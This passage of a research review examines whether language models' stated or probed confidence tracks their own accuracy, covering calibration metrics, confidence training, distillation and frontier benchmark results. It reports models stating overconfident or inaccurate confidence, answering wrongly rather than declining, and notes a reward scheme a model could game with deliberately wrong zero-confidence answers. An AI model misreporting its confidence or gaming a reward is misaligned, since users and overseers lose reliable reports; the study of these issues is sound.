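| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained output still ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its confidence levels did not transfer, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the broadly trained output. It did worse on LAMBADA, where it gave low confidence to everything and its Brier score was 0.431, far above the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The errors on new tasks were mostly underconfidence. On GSM8K, broader training improved calibration but turned the underconfidence into overconfidence.

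Size did help with the ranking. AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks generally rose from the smallest model to the largest, which couldn't happen if each model gave every question the same confidence.

### Accuracy rising to meet a fixed confidence

Those confidences came from inside the model. The confidence that Shen's Qwen2.5 models stated in words moved much less than their accuracy, and simple addition shows the same pattern in the other families. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives back the average confidence. Here is that sum for the smallest and largest model of each family, on the science questions and on TruthfulQA:

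| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | Science | 33.7% to 91.8% | 0.497 to 0.023 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.522 to 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | TruthfulQA | 22.4% to 78.5% | 0.631 to 0.129 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.477 to 0.629 |
| Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | Science | 26.4% to 75.8% | 0.546 to 0.164 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.531 to 0.538 |
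| Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | TruthfulQA | 24.8% to 50.7% | 0.539 to 0.401 | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.503 to 0.519 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 billion | Science | 25.5% to 89.2% | 0.687 to 0.068 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.516 to 0.509 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 billion | TruthfulQA | 23.7% to 67.1% | 0.675 to 0.262 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.489 to 0.640 |

Accuracy rises by 26 to 64 percentage points, while implied confidence rises by 2 to 12. Discrimination clearly improves in only three of the six rows, so the gain in the Qwen models is not a general effect of size.

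Qwen2.5-14B lost its good calibration on harder questions, as the fixed-confidence explanation predicts. Its accuracy was 13 points lower on TruthfulQA than on the science questions, but its implied confidence was less than 3 points lower. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.023 to 0.129.

An extreme case makes the problem plain. Suppose every model in a series answers "90% sure" to every question, and only accuracy improves. With accuracy a, the ECE is |0.9 − a| and the Brier score is 0.81 − 0.8a:

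| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.5 |

The drop in ECE across the first three models does not show that self-knowledge emerges with scale. The fourth model is underconfident, and the third model's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.5 if it took a harder test and got 40% right.

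Rescaling the confidence can't rescue such a series. Let g be any strictly increasing correction, one that always turns a higher confidence into a higher confidence. For a right answer with confidence p⁺ and a wrong one with confidence p⁻, g(p⁺) > g(p⁻) exactly when p⁺ > p⁻, and the two are equal exactly when p⁺ = p⁻. Every pair therefore counts as before:

$$\Pr\bigl(g(p^{+})>g(p^{-})\bigr)+\tfrac12\Pr\bigl(g(p^{+})=g(p^{-})\bigr)=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

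The left side is the AUROC after the correction and the right side is the AUROC before it. A correction that changes the order of the confidences can change the AUROC. Reversing the order of Llama3.2-3B's confidences on TruthfulQA would raise its AUROC from 0.468 to 0.532. But models that always report 90% confidence have no order to change, so their AUROC stays at 0.5.

A low ECE, by contrast, is easy to get. Shen used 200 graded questions to fit Platt scaling, a correction that stretches and shifts the confidences. On the science questions, this cut the ECE of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.497 to 0.022, about the same as that of the uncorrected 14-billion-parameter model, but its AUROC was still 0.522. Temperature scaling did much worse on the weakest models because it can't move a confidence across the 50% mark. If every confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below it,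 the ECE will still exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy.

Shen tested how useful the models' discrimination was in practice by letting each model answer only when its confidence passed a threshold. The threshold had to guarantee, with 95% statistical confidence, an error rate of at most 20%. Only three of the 22 pairings of model and question set had such a threshold. Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.8% of the science questions, where it was accurate enough to need no filter. On TruthfulQA it answered 43.6% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%. A filter that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would have kept 78.5%.

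### Confidence that ignores the answer

Stated confidence is one of several signals, and others might improve with size. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The methods included stated confidence, output probabilities, P(True) and P(IK). Besides the usual measures, they checked whether confidence stays the same when the instructions are merely reworded, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning changes.

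For the second check, each model answered every question ten times. Xia and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning and compared the model's confidence in the most common answer with its confidence in the rarest. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the gap in stated confidence between these two answers was only about 7 points larger than the gap between rewordings of one answer. The equivalent figure was 25 points for P(True) and zero for P(IK), which depends only on the question. Most methods were robust to rewording, but their weakness was that confidence hardly changed between answers with different meanings.

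Larger models did slightly better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC, but the trend was often inconsistent across methods and model families. The improvement with size was also smaller than earlier work had suggested. Xia and colleagues point out that earlier studies often looked at only one or two kinds of confidence.

The usual measures can miss this weakness. In a simulation by the same researchers, an estimator that was given each question's difficulty but did not use the answer got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

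### Uncertainty over long texts

Calibration can also refer to whole texts, where nothing is simply right or wrong. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ask whether a model is as uncertain when it writes as it ought to be. Its entropy is the average of −ln p over text that it writes itself, and its log loss is the same average over text that people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

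$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{model}}\bigl[-\ln p(y\mid x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}\bigl[-\ln p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Too little entropy makes text repetitive, and too much makes it incoherent. Base models start out close to calibrated, but their entropy rises as the text gets longer because they predict each new word from their own slightly odd earlier words.

Cao and colleagues explain the effect of scale with a toy model that goes off the rails whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. Suppose the i-th commonest token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the chance of writing a token seen only once is roughly proportional to

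$$m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

For computer code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3 and a tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as much data. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, because more data keeps adding new rare words and the share of items seen only once hardly shrinks.

Real models behaved similarly. Across four families with up to 72 billion parameters, the exponents for prose were around 0 in the two older families and −0.13 in the two newer ones. For code, they were about −0.2 and −0.35, respectively. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10¹⁰ times as much data, which is infeasible.

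Language models' next-token predictions have almost no calibration error. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), recalibrating the predictions of 45 model checkpoints lowered their log loss by less than 0.34%. This isn't evidence of deep knowledge because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a predictor that ignores the context and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated.

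Both results concern text in general, so they are only indirect evidence about self-knowledge. They do contradict the idea that every kind of calibration improves steadily with scale.

### What post-training does to stated confidence

Post-training can change a model's confidence more than size does. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These models seemed badly miscalibrated, but the same temperature setting, 2.5, largely corrected the problem on three different tests. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that is harder to correct.

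On-policy distillation, a newer technique, can make a model overconfident. The model writes an answer, and a second copy of it, which can also see a worked solution or other help, gives its own probability for every token. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, point out that the training also covers any confidence statement at the end of the answer. Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time on its own and 95% of the time with the solution in view. The first copy learns to express confidence suited to a 95% success rate, though it will work without the solution.

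Zhang and colleagues applied two versions of the technique to two models on chemistry questions and on tasks with software tools. Average confidence rose in all eight cases. They conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but in their own figures accuracy rose more than confidence in every case, so the gap between the two narrowed, which is another instance of Shen's confound. In the most striking case, Qwen3-8B on chemistry, accuracy went from 31.0% to 80.6% and average confidence from 89.7% to 93.5%, which shrank the gap from 58.7 points to 12.9.

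The ranking of answers by confidence is better evidence that distillation did harm. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-8B originally gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs. After one version of distillation, this fell to 8.5%, because the model gave nearly every answer almost full confidence.

Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and their average confidence was close to 100% at every size. Changing the training target had a much larger effect than size. When the researchers replaced the confidence in the training text with the model's actual success rate over eight attempts, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the tool tasks dropped from 99.6% to 69.9%, while its accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%.

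The smallest model was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 30% when it was right about 58% of the time. All these models were trained on graded questions of the same kind as the test, so their better calibration may only reflect having learned how often they get such questions right.

### Frontier models in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also gave the chemistry questions to twelve models released by early 2026. Four of them had almost the same accuracy, which takes the accuracy confound out of the comparison. The last column gives the Brier score of a model that states its own average accuracy every time:

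| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Constant-confidence Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.136 |

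The first four models are within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy but nearly 20 points apart in confidence, so something other than ability must set their confidence levels. A model can beat the score in the last column only if its confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat it. A worse score is harder to interpret, because an overconfident model can score badly even when its confidence ranks its answers usefully.

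The best public evidence on the models of late 2026 concerns whether they decline to answer when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining scores zero. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer whenever p is above one half. The test therefore measures both knowledge and a coarse form of self-knowledge, which is whether the model can tell if it is more likely right than wrong.

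In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and the highest accuracy, 79%. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than it declines to answer. Wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the questions it fails to get right, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate.

More reasoning time barely changes this. At the next two lower effort settings, Fable 5.2 gets 78% and 77% right with net scores of 65 and 64, which implies hallucination rates of about 59% and 57%. The figures are too rounded to distinguish these rates from each other or from the rate at the higher setting. On the test's earlier version, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort. These are all high settings, so the results don't show how a model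 would do without reasoning.

Size doesn't explain the hallucination rates either. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. On the earlier version of the test, a one-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the model's accuracy. The Decoder reported that accuracy on the original test correlated strongly with model size, while the hallucination rate did not. Developers also ranked differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

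Memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores, because net scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Post-training seems the most likely cause of the differences in hallucination rate, since both very small and very capable models can have low rates. But this is an inference, because developers haven't published versions of these models that differ only in post-training.

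### Why released models can't isolate the effect of size

Suppose a developer's small model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30, and its larger successor, which also had new post-training, has an ECE of 0.10. The improvement could be due entirely to the new post-training, if that would also have brought the small model to 0.10, or entirely to size, if the large model would have reached 0.10 with the old post-training. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the small model with the new post-training and the large model with the old, but developers rarely release those versions.

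Even models from one family can differ in more than size. The Llama models in Shen's comparison come from two releases, 3.2 for the smaller two and 3.1 for the largest. Cao and colleagues found that entropy calibration improved faster with size in newer families. They guess that this is because the training data changed, especially in a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text. They couldn't check, because only one of their four families, Pythia, has public training details.

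A few series of models isolate the effect of size. DataDecide contains models of many sizes trained on the same text, with several copies of each that differ only in their random starting point. The disagreement between copies is an outside signal of uncertainty that can be measured directly. In one such series, fits by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply that ten times as many parameters lower the disagreement by about 31% and the error that all copies share by about 42%. Because the shared error falls faster, disagreement reveals a larger share of the error in larger models. But measuring disagreement takes several models, so it isn't information a single model has about itself.

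Controlled series also have limits. They consist mostly of base models, and their larger models are still more accurate, so a fair comparison of calibration must also match models on accuracy. One of the oldest results holds up best against these objections. Kadavath and colleagues trained four models of different sizes in the same way, and the larger ones were better at ranking unfamiliar questions by their own chance of answering correctly. A rise in accuracy while confidence stayed fixed can't explain this improvement, but it could still be that larger models are better at judging which questions are hard for any model.

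## Training confidence on some subjects and testing it on others

Unlike outsiders who test a commercial model on a public benchmark, researchers who train a confidence estimator themselves know which subjects they trained it on. They can therefore test it on other subjects, where memorised success rates from the training subjects would not help. The trivia-trained estimator of Kadavath and colleagues partly passed such a test. Its ability to rank questions by how likely the model was to answer correctly carried over to arithmetic, but the accuracy of its confidence levels did not.

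### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) ran the most informative experiment of this kind, reported in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (mostly university subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a new set of arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five sets in all.

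The models answered without written reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They added a LoRA adapter and a linear probe to each model and trained them to output this probability from the question and its options. They did this five times for every model and set.

The researchers held out whole topics instead of random questions. Estimators trained on subjects such as biology, law and physics judged questions on history, philosophy and computer science. In medicine the held-out topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and in arithmetic, multiplication by a single digit. The researchers chose held-out topics on which the models were about as accurate as on the training topics, so greater difficulty can't explain a failure.

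Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number, but every model improved on every set.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

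A correlation of 0.73 looks like self-knowledge, but Yax and colleagues found that the estimators had often learned to predict something else, answer consistency. For a question x with M options, let p(k | x) be the model's probability of choosing option k. Then

$$\text{consistency}(x)=1-\frac{H(x)}{\ln M},\qquad H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p(k\mid x)\,\ln p(k\mid x)$$

H is the entropy of the model's choices. Consistency is 0 if the model picks at random and 1 if it always picks the same option. The formula doesn't mention the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten and divides the remaining tenth equally among the other three options. Its entropy is 0.435 and ln 4 is 1.386, so its consistency is 1 − 0.435/1.386, or 0.69. Some other cases with four options:

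| The model's choices | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Same wrong answer 90% of the time | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right answer 50%, one wrong answer 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each option 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

Confidence that follows consistency is the same in the first two rows. It is higher in the second row than in the third, although the model in the third row is far more likely to be right.

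This is roughly what happened on the medical questions. The trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model nearly always got right, lower on those it got right some of the time, and high again on many it nearly always got wrong. On four-option arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

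A sensible estimator that can't distinguish a model's true beliefs from its false ones should produce a U. Suppose 70% of the questions a model answers with 0.69 consistency are like the first row of the table and 30% are like the second. The best single forecast for all of them is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 64%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is far too high for every repeated error. If only 40% of such questions in another subject were like the first row, the right forecast would be 38%, and an estimator that still forecast 64% would be 26 points too high. Consistency can therefore rank answers usefully on a new subject even when the confidence levels are wrong.

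Testing every estimator on all five sets gave the same pattern. On arithmetic, the estimators trained on arithmetic followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but on the university and medical questions they followed consistency more closely. Those trained on university or medical questions followed consistency more closely than accuracy on every set, including held-out topics from the set they were trained on.

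Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question was from the training questions. They used a separate model to turn each question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings, and took the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency relative to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 over 38,581 test questions. Arithmetic probably looked like an exception because its held-out topic was so close to the training topics. Single-digit multiplication is much more like two-digit multiplication than philosophy is like physics.

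The two signals also appeared at different times. The match between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed about level. On university and medical questions, confidence later matched the model's accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never did so on the held-out topics. On arithmetic, accuracy became the stronger signal almost at once, on both the training questions and the held-out topics.

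The probe sits at the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are about to be computed, so it might pick up consistency only because of its position. Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe halfway through. The correlation with accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the advantage of accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared. The probe still tracked consistency, so that information is already present in the middle of the network.

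They call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because it depends on the state of the model's own beliefs, and accuracy tracking "third-person", because an outside observer could also learn which topics a model is good at. The experiment doesn't show what happens in very large models. They report that the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters (although one, phi-4, has 14 billion) and that all ran at reduced numerical precision.

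### The confidently repeated error

Errors that a model repeats every time are the best test of whether its confidence reflects more than the consistency of its answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and counted an error as repeated if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

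They then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
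| Probe trained on trivia, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Agreement necessarily does slightly worse than chance on repeated errors, because these errors have perfect agreement. The trivia-trained probe still gets 0.73, so some other information about these errors must carry over from trivia to science, at least when the training examples include repeated errors, as they did here. That information may be only how obscure each question is. The second model helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

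This matters for scaling because AUROC is an average over pairs, so it depends on the mix of errors. Suppose consistency has an AUROC of 0.9 against varying errors and 0.5 against repeated ones, at every model size. If a quarter of a small model's errors are repeated, its overall AUROC is 0.8. If half of a larger model's errors are repeated, its overall AUROC is 0.7. Consistency is then useful for detecting a smaller share of the larger model's errors, even though the larger model makes fewer errors in total.

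Written reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Because the models made fewer errors with reasoning on, the wrong answers in the two modes might have come from different problems, but the effect remained in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Althoubi also combined six confidence signals using one mathematics set, and the combination brought no gain on the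 other benchmarks.

### Transfer to medical and legal questions

Yax and colleagues trained confidence on accuracy, but on new topics it mostly tracked consistency. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, started from consistency. They sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B and counted how many matched the most common one. They looked up how often the most common answer was right at that level of agreement, added a little noise, and trained each model to state the result as its confidence. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA.

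GPT-4.1-mini improved a great deal on new questions from the same three sets. On GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with no overall change in accuracy. The starting ECE was so high partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, leaving an unusually hard selection.

They also trained the model on a second task, in which it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini rated its single answers on three sets that played no part in training. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

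| Training | TruthfulQA | Medical | Legal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.58, 0.33 |
| Rating one answer | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.20 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.58, 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76, 0.13 | 0.79, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training on ratings improved the ranking on all three sets, by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 on familiar subjects. Calibration improved on the medical and legal questions but got worse on TruthfulQA. It may have got worse there because the model learned how agreement relates to accuracy from an unusually hard selection of questions, and this relation doesn't hold for TruthfulQA, where each question had only two options.

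Comparison training did not improve the ratings, and rating training did not improve the comparisons. This is surprising if both depend on one internal estimate, because the model could then compare two questions by picking the one with the higher estimate. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings in both models. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons, but Llama's were slightly worse than after comparison training alone.

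The researchers also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement rate, without converting it to accuracy. On familiar subjects, its AUROC was almost unchanged, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. Consistency therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain in ranking, while the answer key mainly corrected the confidence levels.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit on transfer. Its trained predictors worked on unseen question sets within a domain such as factual recall, but did substantially worse when trained on factual recall and tested on mathematics.

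### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a lucky guess pays as well as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract the squared error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

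$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

The average score is highest at q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but 0.20 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

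They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on six other sets that included trivia, mathematics and science:

| Training | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
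| Reward with squared error | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% while the model remained almost fully confident. With the new reward, the ranking carried over almost intact to the other datasets, but the calibration error there was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high, and that the model can still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

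The ranking didn't always transfer this well. A model trained on mathematics instead, both to answer and to judge its answers, had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 elsewhere. A separate classifier, trained from the same base model to grade another model's mathematics answers, scored 0.78 on mathematics and 0.55 elsewhere. The model that did both tasks was therefore a worse judge than the classifier on mathematics but slightly better on other problems. It also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty after answering, so some of its success may come from checking the answer.

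Reinforcement learning does not easily teach a model to use the whole confidence scale. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that written confidence tends to collapse to a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this concentration lasts throughout training even when the reward penalises miscalibration. Supervised training before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, over 16 benchmarks covering mathematics and other subjects.

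A larger number of confidence values isn't necessarily more informative, though. When Steyvers and colleagues added noise to their training targets, the number of distinct confidence values on TriviaQA rose from 12 to 81, but calibration and discrimination didn't measurably improve.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly reward a model for stating confidence that matches the agreement among its own answers. They give extra weight to good responses when the model also correctly predicts how close that match will be. They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 on average and Llama3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.84. Reinforcement learning without the extra weighting gave 0.51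 and 0.77. This is strong transfer from a single subject, but a model that always repeats the same error with 100% confidence would also score 1.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the model's answers instead. It rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, which directly discourages repeated errors. If this works, consistency becomes a better guide to accuracy even if the model's ability to monitor itself stays the same.

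### Revealing a self-model or teaching a rule

Training might reveal a self-model that was already there, or it might teach a rule that works only near the training questions. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, offer some of the best evidence for the first reading. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They then made many randomly altered copies of the model and moved its weights towards the copies that answered best and judged themselves best. Their measure is

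$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know the answer. The false alarm rate is the same share for questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into standard deviations of a bell curve. A model that claims to know 69% of the answers it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. Always claiming to know the answer doesn't raise a model's d′.

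| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Larger Qwen models do better than smaller ones before confidence training, but not after it. The smallest could apparently already do about as well as the largest, or could at least learn to. At least on trivia, then, the effect of size before this training may largely reflect how well models report what they know. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 without the training.

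The improvement also carried over to a prompt not used in training, which allowed the model to reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The 3-billion-parameter model appropriately answered or declined in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

In another test, Park and colleagues first taught the smallest model facts about invented events and then trained its self-judgement on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. It can't have learned its success rate on these facts from trivia. But it had been trained on only half of the question-and-answer pairs and got about 51% right, so it could have judged itself well by recognising questions it had seen. That would still be a narrow kind of self-knowledge.

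The amount of training needed is ambiguous evidence. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that training on about 1,000 graded examples beat prompting and sampling methods, which suggests that most of the information was already in the model. But on open-ended questions, a probe on the unchanged model wasn't enough, and they had to adjust the model's weights as well. Their weakest trained model, with 7 billion parameters, was also better at judging its answers than any of the larger and newer models they had only prompted.

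The evidence best fits a mixture of the two readings. Information about consistency seems to be present before training, since estimators pick it up early and it carries over to new subjects. It meets this report's definition of general self-modelling for one question, whether the model would give the same answer again. Training mostly adds knowledge of how often consistent answers are right in the training subjects, which transfers poorly to other subjects.

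Larger models could change this conclusion. To find out, researchers could train confidence in models of many sizes on the same graded questions, then use AUROC to measure how well that confidence separates equally consistent right and wrong answers on distant subjects. If training reveals a self-model that grows with scale, this AUROC should rise with model size, larger models should need fewer examples, and training a large model to rate single answers should also improve its comparisons. If training teaches a local rule, AUROC should stay near 0.5 on distant subjects at every size and improve only on questions close to the training questions.

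A rise in ordinary AUROC wouldn't be conclusive, because it could happen just because consistency predicts accuracy better in more capable models. Even a rise in the matched AUROC could come from models getting better at recognizing which questions are hard for any model.

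## Whether a model's confidence is about itself or about the question

A model can seem to know its own limits just by recognising which questions are hard for every model. Researchers can control for this by checking whether a second model's confidence predicts the first model's successes as well as the first model's own confidence does.

A model's confidence carries a lot of information about how hard a question is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of the other models that got it wrong. They also reworded each problem in seven ways without changing its meaning, and counted how often a model's answers disagreed. The more a model's answers varied, the more often other models failed, with rank correlations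 of 0.53 and 0.56 on the two sets. On problems the model had solved, the correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the models got wrong, but it answered only two of the seven rewordings correctly.

Unstable answers may still reflect the model's own reliability. A model that solved a problem on its one graded attempt might solve it only half the time, and its varying answers would be a fair sign of that. But unstable answers overlap so much with other models' failures that a test of self-knowledge has to separate the model's own reliability from the difficulty of the question.

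### Asking 20 models what they can answer

Moran and Whiting ran this control on 20 models from seven developers. Their six benchmarks covered general facts (SQuAD), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contracts (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). For most benchmarks, they held back something helpful, such as a Wikipedia passage or the multiple-choice options, and asked the model whether it could answer correctly without that help. Each model answered yes or no once per question.

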